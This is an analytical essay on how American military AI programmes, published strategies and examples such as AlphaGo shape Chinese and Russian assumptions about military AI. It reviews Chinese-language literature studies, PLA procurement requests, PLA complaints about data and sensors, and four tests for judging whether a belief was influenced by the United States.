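# How perceptions of the United States shape Chinese and Russian assumptions about military AI

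## The three powers, their military AI and the question of influence

The armed forces of the United States, China and Russia are all adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to help analyse intelligence, choose targets, steer drones and supply troops. Many Chinese and Russian military writers expect AI to decide who wins future wars. How much of that expectation comes from watching the United States?

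If Chinese planners want AI chiefly because the Americans seem to have it, American announcements, budgets and wars help shape Chinese forces, whether or not American officials intend it. If the planners' reasons are mostly domestic, American behaviour will have fairly little effect on those forces.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) provides some direct evidence for China. It examined 140 Chinese-language articles published between 1988 and 2022. The writers used the United States as a yardstick and a model, and American success was a primary source of their anxiety. Most were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics publishing openly, so the articles show how China's strategic community argues but are only weak evidence of what its high command has decided. Chinese beliefs about military AI may also come from party doctrine, China's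 own technology companies and the war in Ukraine.

### What armed forces use AI for

Most military AI sorts through information. Intelligence staffs receive more satellite images, radio intercepts and drone video than people can look through, so they use software to pick out ships, vehicles or radar signals and to merge reports from different sensors into a single picture. Decision-support systems use that picture to recommend actions, such as which target to strike, with which weapon and in what order. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta as examples. It finds that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want such systems at every level from grand strategy down to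 the single strike.

AI can navigate a drone, recognise a target, or keep a swarm in formation while its drones divide up the work. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real aircraft, and that one operator could control more than 200 drones. The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) cites this report and draws on more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties.

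AI for supply is probably closer to daily use than more glamorous applications. PLA units told Chinese media that they already manage warehouses with AI, and PLA researchers want it to forecast how much fuel aircraft will need and when parts will fail. Wang and colleagues caution that Chinese media rarely cover AI in weapons in as much depth as AI in logistics. The coverage is therefore a poor guide to how the PLA divides its effort between them.

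Many of these uses are part of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose a warship is sailing a few hundred kilometres off a hostile coast. A satellite detects an object on the water. Analysts work out whether it is a destroyer or a tanker, track it, and choose a missile that can reach it. A commander decides whether to fire, and after the strike a drone checks whether the ship is still afloat. At 30 knots the ship covers about 55 kilometres in an hour, so a force that takes an hour to go from satellite picture to launch may well fire at empty water. Planners hope that AI will cut the hour to minutes by recognising the ship, predicting its course and ranking the available weapons.

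Chinese researchers are working on nearly all of those steps, from spotting radar jamming to planning a missile's path. Wang and colleagues quote two writers from an air-defence brigade in China's Eastern Theater Command who expect this work to lead to software that allocates strikes much as a taxi app allocates rides. The software would issue a live list of targets, estimate what each available weapon could do to them, and allocate the strikes, with no weapon assigned in advance.

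It is unclear how close the PLA is to this. Wang and colleagues judged that the AI of late 2025 was better suited to finding and classifying targets than to deciding what to do about them, at least in ambiguous situations. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concluded that the PLA could face serious difficulty with targets it had not planned for, which are the ones where a fast kill chain would matter most.

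### The PLA's three stages

The Communist Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The party describes military modernization in three successive stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern ships, aircraft and vehicles that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization is the PLA's term for linking weapons, sensors and commanders through information networks. Intelligentization means building AI into weapons, command and support. The order makes sense because modern weapons produce data, networks collect it, and eventually there is more than people can handle unaided.

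In practice the stages overlap. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 required the military to develop all three together. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and had purposefully kept the definitions vague. An officer who calls for intelligentization may mean anything from an automated warehouse to a swarm that picks its own targets, so it is hard to say exactly what an American example has influenced.

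Xi's goal is a "world-class" military by the middle of the century, a phrase that does not name the United States. Among American analysts, Wang and colleagues take the goal to mean matching or exceeding American capabilities, and the US defence department, now styled the Department of War, reads Chinese ambitions in much the same way. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that the PLA measures its concepts and capabilities against the "strong enemy", meaning the United States. These are interpretations, but reasonable ones, since a force can only be world-class by comparison with others and no other military offers a higher standard than that of the United States.

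On 30 July 2026 Xi described the AI part of the programme in new terms. At a study session of the Politburo, one of the party's highest bodies, he called for the military to make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for further work on the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reported. He also pressed the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding. The Department of War believes those goals include being able to fight and win a war over Taiwan.

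Xinhua, the state news agency, did not mention the United States in its account. Xi named combat capability as the test of modernization and demanded absolute party leadership, political loyalty and a continued fight against corruption. The omission proves little, because a public summary is unlikely to name an opponent. But the account does show that Xi can present military AI to the party entirely as a matter of China's own development.

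### Russia, and why both look to America

Russia starts from a weaker position and is learning in combat. Its two main strategic priorities are unmanned systems and AI, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that the military applies AI selectively, wherever it brings results on the battlefield: target recognition and drone guidance come first, while software that reads and processes staff documents remains experimental. Defence Minister Andrey Belousov said in December 2025 that deliveries of unmanned systems with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation had begun that year, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). By March 2026 the new Unmanned Systems Forces had five brigades,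 nine regiments and twelve separate battalions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*. Russia's position is worse in generative AI, which produces text and images. A monitoring body that the Russian government set up in 2023 estimates that the country is three to five years behind the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

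China and Russia both have reason to measure themselves against the United States. It has the strongest military either might have to fight, China over Taiwan and Russia in a war with NATO. It also leads in much of the underlying technology and publishes a great deal about its plans. But a Russian commander who needs a better drone quickly can learn more from the Ukrainian brigade he is fighting than from American strategy papers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, found in *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) that Ukraine usually innovates first and Russia then copies the innovation and scales it up.

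### Ways in which one military can influence another

This kind of influence affects strategic assumptions, the beliefs about future war that planners rely on. One such assumption is that the side that makes decisions faster wins. It justifies spending on sensors, networks and automation, and a planner who doubted it would spend the money elsewhere.

A military may emulate a rival by copying an idea that works or appears to work. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan that, according to several analysts cited by Zeng, closely resembled American strategy papers from the year before. The timing and the attention Chinese strategists had paid to the American papers strengthen the evidence of copying. Resemblance alone would be weak evidence, because two governments facing the same technology may well write similar plans.

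In an asymmetric response, a military answers a rival's strength by attacking its weak points instead of matching it. Probasco and colleagues found an emphasis on PLA requests for AI that can detect American vessels on and under the sea or counter American space systems. These requests fit the description. The American example matters as much here as in emulation, but the resulting weapons may look nothing like American ones, so anyone who looked only for copies would miss the American influence.

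In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. If the United States learned to find Chinese missile launchers faster in order to protect its ships, Chinese commanders would have less time to react and a reason to automate their forces, which would put the ships in danger again. In a mirror image, each side sees itself as defensive and the other as the aggressor. The Department of War wrote that it wants only to deny any country the ability to dominate the United States or its allies, Xi speaks of safeguarding China's sovereignty and security, and each government regards the other's build-up as the threat.

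### From observation to response, and back to Washington

The influence can be traced as a sequence in which China and Russia observe the United States, compare themselves with it, grow fearful and respond. The United States then observes their response.

China and Russia can easily observe American military AI policy because American officials publish a large volume of strategies, budgets and testimony. These range from the Third Offset Strategy of 2014, a programme to keep a technical lead over China and Russia partly through AI and autonomy, to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

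Comparisons with the United States can be misleading when they rely on strategy papers, which describe what their authors hope to build. A foreign reader who mistakes those plans for working systems will overrate the United States and underrate their own country's forces. Chinese authors in Zeng's collection called their own military's progress "relatively lagging behind", and much of the material they had for comparison consisted of American plans.

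Military planners who compare their forces with a stronger rival's can become fearful when they expect the gap to grow. China's 2019 defence white paper, quoted in Brookings (2020), warned of "technology surprise and a growing technological generation gap". A generation gap here means a lead so large that the weaker side's forces belong to an earlier kind of warfare. Planners who see a rival ahead may instead conclude that the rival is wasting money, or that competing is not worthwhile.

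The response is where influence should leave physical evidence, but it is also where influence is hardest to separate from other causes. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for bidders in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests they examined on command, intelligence and targeting had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting more than buying in bulk. Many of the requests were plainly made with American forces in mind. But the PLA also wants decision-support systems because it thinks its own officers have weaknesses that software could make up for. It would have that motive even if the United States had never bought any military software, and a single purchase can serve both purposes.

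American observers then study the response. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) reported the Department of War's judgement that China had been catching up in generative AI. The department was less impressed by the military products shown at the 2024 Zhuhai air show, and described their AI features as either aspirational or modest. Experts told Euronews in June 2026 (*'AI is the key to global power status'*) that the true extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite the public displays, so Washington is also comparing itself with a rival on incomplete information.

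The chain can then become a loop of action and reaction, in which each side responds to the other's real or supposed military choices. Formal models of arms competition describe such loops mathematically, but the American reading of Chinese purchasing is a plain example. Having seen how quickly the PLA orders prototypes, Probasco and colleagues urge American leaders to reform defence acquisition and create the conditions for rapid experiments of their own. If Washington takes the advice, PLA analysts will have a new American programme to study.

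## How researchers measure American influence on rival thinking

PLA analysts could learn a good deal about a new American programme without spying, because the Pentagon publishes its plans and its research agencies describe many of the projects they fund. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Dahm (2020) found that Chinese military authors cited the Pentagon's AI strategy, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the findings of a national commission on AI as evidence that the United States meant to dominate the field.

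The PLA also pays for help collecting and translating foreign material. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study for the security company Recorded Future, identified 50 projects between January 2019 and January 2023 in which the PLA or Chinese defence firms sought open-source intelligence. Their subjects included foreign doctrine, weapons, exercises and decision-making, the US Marine Corps's operational concepts, and foreign research on AI. In September 2020 a body associated with the PLA's Academy of Military Science advertised for software to collect and translate foreign scientific material automatically, instead of browsing websites and pasting text by hand. Responsible Statecraft (2023) objected that such collection should surprise nobody. That is fair, but the procurement records are still useful evidence that PLA organisations seek out American material, which an argument about influence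 would otherwise have to assume.

American budgets are a poor guide to American military AI. The Pentagon's request for 2021 listed $841 million in direct AI spending, about 0.1 per cent of a $705 billion total, but Dahm points out that this left out the AI inside other weapons programmes. A reader in Beijing who relied on the budget would underestimate American military AI, whereas strategy papers can lead readers to overestimate it.

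Commercial products are easier to judge because Chinese engineers can try them. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) thought it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had used generative models, including some from foreign companies, to develop intelligence tools. Wars let rivals see American methods used against an enemy. According to CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Chinese strategists concluded from the 1991 Gulf War that information dominance was a defining American advantage.

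### What outsiders can see of China

The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* argues that Chinese observers can judge American intentions much more precisely than Americans can judge Chinese ones, because American political debates, budgets and strategic documents are far more accessible. Foreign researchers studying China rely mainly on official speeches and white papers, military newspapers, academic journals and procurement notices. This material is plentiful, but most of it is in Chinese. *China's Army in 2025* describes a collection of official reporting on the PLA's ground forces with 600 articles in Chinese, totaling more than 2,400 pages, and 186 in English, totaling roughly 180 pages.

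These sources differ in authority. Heginbotham (2021), in *Chinese Views of the Military Balance in the Western Pacific*, notes that leaders' statements set out the official view, but that official texts tend to avoid comparing Chinese forces directly with American ones. Academics and journalists can be more explicit. In Dahm's judgement, an article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, has the establishment's tacit endorsement but is far from authoritative guidance. This makes American influence harder to measure, because the writers who discuss the United States most openly often have the least authority.

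Access has also worsened. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database. Victor (2024), in *China’s Thickening Information Fog*, reports that they had regained some of it by 2024 but that some journals on national security remained closed. Chinese books with unusual insight into the party and the military also became harder to find. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese views of military AI comes from CNKI, so a researcher who repeated an earlier search today might get a different set of articles even if Chinese authors' views had not changed.

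### The 140 articles

The most direct attempt to measure American influence is Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a policy paper published in *International Affairs* in March 2025. Zeng searched CNKI for articles with both *zhineng* ("intelligent", also part of the Chinese term for AI) and *junshi* ("military") in the title. The search returned 140 articles containing more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Zeng reviewed each article and used text-analysis software to count words.

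Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 per cent, mention the United States. Its name appears more often than the names of all other countries combined, with Russia a distant second. It is also among the 20 most frequent words in the collection, leaving aside "AI", "intelligent" and "military". The most common phrases containing it include "the US publishes" and "the US proposes", a sign that the authors relied heavily on American documents.

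The earliest article, from 1988, was about software to support military decisions. In it, Qian Xiaojiang described rapid American progress and suggested that China should feel some urgency. The practice of citing American progress to call for Chinese effort is therefore older than the present rivalry over AI. Few articles followed until 2015, when the number began to climb.

The counts in Zeng's study measure attention to the United States, not its influence. An author may list an American project as an example and then make an argument that does not depend on it. The study also has no comparison group. Chinese articles about submarines, or British articles about military AI, would probably mention the United States often too, so the counts cannot show how much of this attention is specific to Chinese thinking about AI. Fifty of the articles do not mention the United States at all. The better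 evidence in the study comes from reading the passages where authors give American plans as a reason for China to act.

A search that requires two particular words in the title also misses many relevant works. Chinese authors write about military AI under headings such as unmanned combat, cognitive warfare and algorithms. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a *PLA Daily* article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, discusses artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Its Chinese title contains neither of Zeng's words, even though Hu co-wrote the most cited article in Zeng's collection. Engineering papers are just as easy to miss. In a paper cited by Wang and colleagues, Lu Chen and colleagues used a neural network to predict how a wargame would develop, but their title contains neither word.

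Another search of the same database gives some idea of how much is missing. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET used pairs of keywords and then checked titles and abstracts for relevance. It found 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022 alone, nearly as many as Zeng found over 35 years.

The omissions probably inflate the American share. Articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title tend to be general surveys, which discuss foreign countries more than engineering papers do. At least two of Zeng's articles have "military" in the title partly because they are about the world's "military powers", so they could hardly avoid discussing the United States. Zeng acknowledges that the collection also leans towards enthusiasts. Few others in it were as cautious as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could harm the PLA's modernization.

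### Research papers and purchase requests

In a RAND review published in March 2026, Wang and colleagues set out to learn what PLA researchers were working on, and did not count references to the United States. Their material dates from January 2024 to July 2025. They began with a few journals and added others as they came across them, a method known as snowball selection, until they had 16. Some belong to PLA institutions, and others are technical journals in which PLA researchers often publish. They also reviewed the journal publications of staff at one college of the National University of Defense Technology, and searched *PLA Daily* and state television by keyword.

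Wang and colleagues' selection included much of the engineering work that Zeng's search would miss. But many of the journals do not put full texts online, so Wang and colleagues sometimes had to work from abstracts or summaries and could easily miss references to American programmes deep in a paper. The articles were also too recent for citation counts to show which ones mattered. Wang and colleagues considered their selection meaningful partly because its themes matched the PLA's stated goal of faster kill chains. That is weak support, since researchers whose careers depend on the PLA have good reason to choose such themes.

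Wang and colleagues' most useful check was to compare journals with news reports. Unlike AI for logistics, AI for speeding up battlefield decisions or getting several machines to work together appeared only in conceptual discussion, with no publicized results. Either the PLA has not got that far or it is not disclosing its progress. PLA authors also wrote little about the risk that AI might escalate a war, but the researchers could not tell whether these writers were uninterested, left the matter to civilians or discussed it in classified journals.

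Probasco and colleagues' study of procurement requests gets closer to decisions, because a unit that publishes a request has at least settled on something it wants. They used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out AI-related notices from a larger set of PLA documents, and the model also translated them. They then reviewed a large subset by hand and went back to the Chinese text for their analysis. They did not count requests by military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Their finding that the PLA emphasizes AI to counter American strengths is therefore a judgement about where requests seemed to cluster.

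The sample presumably omits secret work and large contracts with the state arms makers. The PLA published these notices to attract commercial companies, especially ones that had not worked with it before, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among them. The notices have also gone offline, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers cannot easily check the team's interpretation.

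A request does not show that anyone delivered anything. A contract award shows more, because the buyer has chosen a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses 2,857 award notices from the same two years. But an award does not prove that the product worked or that troops use it. Researchers need evidence from exercises, deployments or combat to show that.

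Each kind of source can therefore show something different. An article shows that its author made an argument and an editor allowed it into print. A large set of articles can show that the argument was common, and a leader's speech can show that it was official policy. Only procurement records show that anyone was preparing to spend money on the idea, and they seldom include the buyer's reasons. Zeng's articles end in 2022, before the requests and papers in the other two studies appeared. Any difference between the studies' findings could come from the date or the type of source, so the three should not be treated as repeated measurements of the same thing.

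### Why an author might cite America

Chinese authors may have reasons to mention the United States, such as money, that have little to do with what they believe about it. Zeng opens his study with a quotation from Wang Li, who wrote in an article that China "urgently needs to catch up" with American military AI. Wang Li worked for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large state-owned defence contractor that would expect to be paid for some of that work. He may have been entirely sincere, but someone at a defence contractor would be expected to write this whether or not he believed it.

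The armed services have similar incentives. The Asan Forum suggests that competition for money has led the Chinese navy to emphasize long-range missions, which need expensive ships. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports that critics make the same complaint about Washington, arguing that talk of an AI cold war serves technology firms and defence contractors. Even an insincere reference to America is still evidence, because people who use the American example to ask for money expect officials to respond to it. The reference may therefore be better evidence of what the officials think than of what the author thinks.

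Praising the Americans can also be a safe way to criticise the PLA. CSET noted that open criticism of the PLA could have professional consequences, so it treated authors' recommendations as signs of where they thought the PLA was weak. Articles about foreign forces can be read the same way. An officer who describes in detail how well the Americans test their software may be implying that his own service tests badly. Leaders also exaggerate for effect. Heginbotham thinks that Xi's criticisms of the PLA identify real problems but are largely meant to browbeat it into accepting reform. If so, they are unreliable evidence of how far behind the United States Xi believes it to be.

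CSET warned that Chinese authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications. Either would make the surviving articles look more unanimous than Chinese opinion is.

Agreement between American and Chinese analysts can also mislead, because a Chinese article that seems to confirm an American's view may be repeating Western research. Chinese analysts read translations of Western studies, and one Chinese institute published an unauthorized translation, more than 500 pages long, of RAND's 2015 comparison of the two militaries. Western studies also draw heavily on published Chinese sources. Heginbotham suggests that this exchange partly explains why the two sides' assessments are so alike.

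### Four tests of influence

None of these sources proves influence by itself. A claim that the United States shaped a particular Chinese or Russian belief is more convincing if it passes four tests: timing, borrowed content, the author's stated reason and other possible causes. The tests apply to Russia as well as China, although Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and Probasco and colleagues studied only China.

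**Timing.** An American event can have caused a belief only if it came first and the people who hold the belief knew about it. This test is better at ruling claims out than at confirming them. The surge in Zeng's articles fits this order, since it followed the announcement of the Third Offset Strategy in late 2014. But in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a leading human player at the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. Researchers cannot use annual totals to separate the effects of these events from one another or from the general progress of the technology. Some Chinese AI initiatives had also begun before 2016.

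Researchers can look for content borrowed from American sources. Broad agreement is poor evidence of copying, since Dahm found that Chinese, Russian and Western militaries all seemed to see advantages in swarms of autonomous machines. Specific terms are more useful. For example, Chinese authors often use the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, and they are very unlikely to have invented the same acronym independently. Sometimes writers cite American sources openly. According to Haver, a lecturer at the PLA's National Defence University did so repeatedly in 2022, using American and NATO handbooks to argue for Chinese standards on open-source intelligence.

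Mistakes can also help researchers trace where writers got their information. One article that Zeng quotes dates the Third Offset Strategy to 2016, about two years late. If several other articles contained the same error, it would suggest that their writers were copying one another instead of reading the American documents.

The test has two weaknesses. First, a borrowed term may acquire a new use. Chinese authors take up American ideas about speed, for example, but in Dahm's account they apply them mainly to paralysing an enemy's information networks. Second, the test misses asymmetric responses. To find those, researchers need to look for a match between the Chinese system and the American one it is meant to defeat.

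Some authors say outright that they are responding to the United States. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, a Chinese paper, presents American military AI as the reason for China to strengthen its own. Statements like this deserve more weight when the author has nothing to gain from them, such as funding, and when the same reason appears in documents for different audiences.

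The hardest test is whether the same belief would have arisen without the American example, and often it might have. Dahm argues that Chinese ideas about intelligentized warfare extend the PLA's own theory of informatized warfare, which put control of information at the centre of military operations long before the current interest in AI. Party rule provides other motives. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that the American chatbot made Chinese officials and experts anxious about ideology and the security of the regime, as well as about losing ground in the technological competition. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, identified party-led human control as one of three defining principles in the Chinese debate. Because the party insists on commanding the army, it would want control over the army's AI regardless of what the United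 States did.

A domestic cause may itself have an American cause. If Chinese strategists learned from the Gulf War to value information, then the United States had already influenced the theory that Dahm treats as China's own before AI arrived. The answer to this test can therefore depend on how far back one looks. It may also be a matter of degree, since China might have built military AI anyway, but later, with less money, or for different targets.

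## China's fear of a gap it cannot close

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The following year it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player. Go is an ancient Chinese game with far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so strong players rely heavily on intuition. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then improved by playing itself. Officers could see a parallel with command, which also requires judging situations too complicated to calculate.

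The AlphaGo matches shocked China's defence community as well as the public, according to Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. The most cited article in the collection, which Hu Xiaofeng co-wrote in 2016, explained how the program worked and concluded that its success could lead to a revolution in military decision-making. Hu, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

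AlphaGo is odd evidence of American influence. DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by an American company, built it to play a board game, and the American government had no part in the matches. Zeng nevertheless counts AlphaGo among the American advances that alarmed Chinese strategists. If that is right, some of what frightens the PLA about America is outside the American government's control. But a wholly British AlphaGo might have caused much the same shock.

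PLA writers were still drawing lessons from Go in 2023. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* printed that year. Some discussed AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that beat AlphaGo without studying any human games, and inferred that AI might predict future wars without learning from past ones. This would suit the PLA, which has not fought a war for more than four decades. But AlphaZero could learn Go by playing itself because the game has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. A war simulation depends on what its designers believe about weapons and the enemy, and a computer trained in it learns only those beliefs.

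### Why there might be no time to catch up

Hu explained the fear most clearly in another 2016 article, on machine intelligence in command systems. He drew inspiration from AlphaGo and from Deep Green, a US military research project on software to simulate how a battle might develop. He warned against expecting quick success and against doing nothing. He quoted a saying that the PLA had failed to catch up in mechanization, was desperately catching up in informatization and must not lag in intelligentization.

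Hu thought the three stages differed more than the saying implied. A force that falls behind in mechanization can catch up fairly easily by replacing its equipment. Catching up in informatization takes longer, because it depends on accumulated experience and scale, but a force can still do it gradually. A force that falls behind in intelligentization might stay behind for good, because "war may not give you time to catch up".

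This argument is incomplete. War could also break out before the PLA had enough ships, so a shortage of time does not by itself distinguish AI from other military capabilities. Hu must also assume that AI would make a war so short or so one-sided that the loser could not adapt during it. He and Rong Ming came close to saying this in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), where they wrote that the weaker side might get no chance to act. The war in Ukraine is evidence against the assumption, at least for long wars, since Russia has had time to copy Ukrainian drone innovations. A war over Taiwan might be much shorter, which would make Hu's argument stronger.

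If Hu is right, the size of today's gap matters less than the chance that it will become permanent. A planner who accepts this does not need proof that American systems work before asking for Chinese ones, because buying AI that does not work would waste money, but waiting too long could mean defeat. Even a small or uncertain American lead can therefore cause great fear.

Wang Li, the defence-industry author whom Zeng quotes, made a similar argument in 2017, warning of a "huge generation gap" if China missed its opportunity and writing that "being backward means being under the control of others". American AI gave this fear a new focus, but the fear is much older than military AI. Wang's wording resembles a familiar Chinese saying that the backward get beaten, which people associate with the foreign invasions of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

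One article in Zeng's collection argued that China trailed Israel and Russia, as well as the United States, in putting military AI to practical use. Overall, Chinese authors focused on catching up with the United States and said much less about overtaking it.

### Overtaking on the curve

Some senior officers were more ambitious. According to CSET, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who served at the Central Military Commission, described intelligentization in October 2017 as a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". The phrase comes from motor racing, where a driver may pass the leader when the leader brakes for a bend. The United States spent decades building its aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and networks. If AI changes what wins battles, some of that investment will lose its value, and the PLA will not have to match it before pulling ahead.

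Chinese theorists also wrote of a chance for "leapfrog development", according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an article from CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. Some were overenthusiastic, and one expected *Star Wars* to become reality.

The ambition remained in 2025. Wang and colleagues cite Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, who wrote that the PLA's strategy was to use AI, machine learning and cloud computing to create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Fu presumably meant a gap in China's favour, whereas Wang Li and the 2019 defence white paper had used the same idea to describe how China might fall behind.

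The same writer can hope that China will overtake the United States and fear that it will fall behind for good. Most of the writers in CSET's study thought the United States was ahead in military AI, but they also tended to think that the PLA could overtake it by moving quickly. If AI makes many older weapons less valuable, and whoever then takes the lead in AI is very hard to dislodge, a country that is behind has a chance to catch up, but perhaps only one. Someone who believes this will be both excited about the chance and afraid of missing it, and will ask for more spending on AI for either reason.

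This hope is weaker if the Americans are also ahead in AI, because a change that makes AI more important should then help them. To overtake the United States, China would need to be better at something the change makes more valuable, possibly mass production. Wang and colleagues point out that China is a global leader in making cheap drones, and they cite a RAND hypothesis that AI might give quantity an advantage over quality. If the hypothesis is correct, the PLA has a real chance to get ahead, though it would depend as much on China's manufacturing as on its AI.

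Fu also expected intelligentization to build on mechanization and informatization. If so, the PLA can hardly skip those earlier stages. Its own writers have many complaints about its progress on them.

### What PLA authors say holds them back

The articles in CSET's study date from 2020 to 2022, so they record earlier opinion. Of the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI, 20 came from the PLA or its academies and 16 from the defence industry. One group at Tsinghua University, a leading civilian institution, wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. CSET thought this might be an overstatement.

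Many authors complained about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. The PLA has no recent combat data, and authors doubted that its exercises were large or intense enough to make up for this. Even a real battle might not help much, because a program that learns to recognize missile launchers needs someone to label which images show launchers and which show decoys, and the enemy is trying to make the two look alike.

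They also complained about equipment. The vice chairman of a sensor-industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones in quality. He also wanted the state to fund companies developing sensor technology, so his gloomy assessment helped his own industry's case. Other authors worried that data links could not carry enough drone video for real-time analysis. Several said the PLA lacked technical standards, without which equipment from different suppliers may not work together. Testing was expensive, and no one could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

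Most of these problems are in informatization (sensors, digital records and communications), where Hu thought a laggard could catch up only gradually. If AI depends on informatization, the PLA's progress in AI will probably be gradual too.

The authors suggested several workarounds. The PLA could generate artificial data, or use methods that learn from small samples. It could adapt a model that already works in a similar field, or pay commercial firms to process its data. Some proposed making up for poor sensors by using many of them.

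Authors who wanted the PLA to slow down could also point to American problems. One paper cited a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the most advanced militaries were vulnerable. Other authors noted that the Americans had trouble getting their unmanned systems to work together and had put off expanding their numbers while they dealt with the problem.

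Wang and colleagues' material, from 2024 and 2025, suggests that much of this had not changed. PLA authors still complained of scarce data and inadequate algorithms. Journal articles on bandwidth, delays and interference suggest that communications also remained a problem. Authors worried that the enemy would use AI against the PLA, that software might contain hidden backdoors, and that AI could create "information cocoons", in which people see only what fits their existing views.

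They also thought that military decision-makers knew too little about AI. The military hopes software will make up for its officers' weaknesses, but commanders who do not understand the software will struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones. This may be hardest for the officers who most need the help.

The two studies seem to disagree about escalation. Most of the authors CSET cites thought that emerging technologies could harm strategic stability, for example by encouraging pre-emptive strikes, whereas Wang and colleagues found little on the subject. This difference does not show that the PLA had stopped worrying, because CSET's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so it was bound to find authors interested in them. Takagi also found warnings about unintended first strikes in *PLA Daily* in 2023, between the periods the two studies cover.

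### The case for caution

Li Hao and Du Yanbo objected to the haste itself, writing in 2022 that the introduction of AI might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Whether or not they meant to, they in effect answered Hu, who had considered the consequences of adopting AI too late. A military that adopts AI badly, reorganizing itself around software that does not work, also loses time and must undo its mistakes before it can start again.

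Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found similar caution in many *PLA Daily* articles. In *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the US National Defense University, he tested some American experts' suggestion that Chinese theorists overlooked the weaknesses of AI. In his sample, 132 articles discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. Many warned that unmanned weapons might get out of control, or that biased data might cause them to malfunction. Some pointed out that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data.

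Takagi concluded that the PLA understood the limits of AI and was betting on it anyway. Some PLA writers thought that models with enough data and artificial neurons would develop new abilities, and pointed to ChatGPT as proof. They expected AI to improve commanders' decisions at first, then to write whole operational plans, and eventually to dominate decisions on the battlefield. They also noted that AI had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam, and inferred that it might well surpass most commanders. The figure matches one OpenAI had published for GPT-4. As with AlphaGo, PLA writers based a forecast about war on a civilian result from an American company. The exam was weak evidence, because its questions have known answers and candidates don't face an opponent who is trying to defeat them.

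One argument in the newspaper compared war with traffic in early twentieth-century London. Nobody could work out what to do with the manure from the city's 300,000 horses, but the problem disappeared when cars replaced them. AI might likewise bring a new kind of war in which today's difficulties no longer matter. This reasoning could be used to dismiss any objection, because it gives no way of telling which problems will disappear. An enemy who deceives sensors today would still have good reason to do so.

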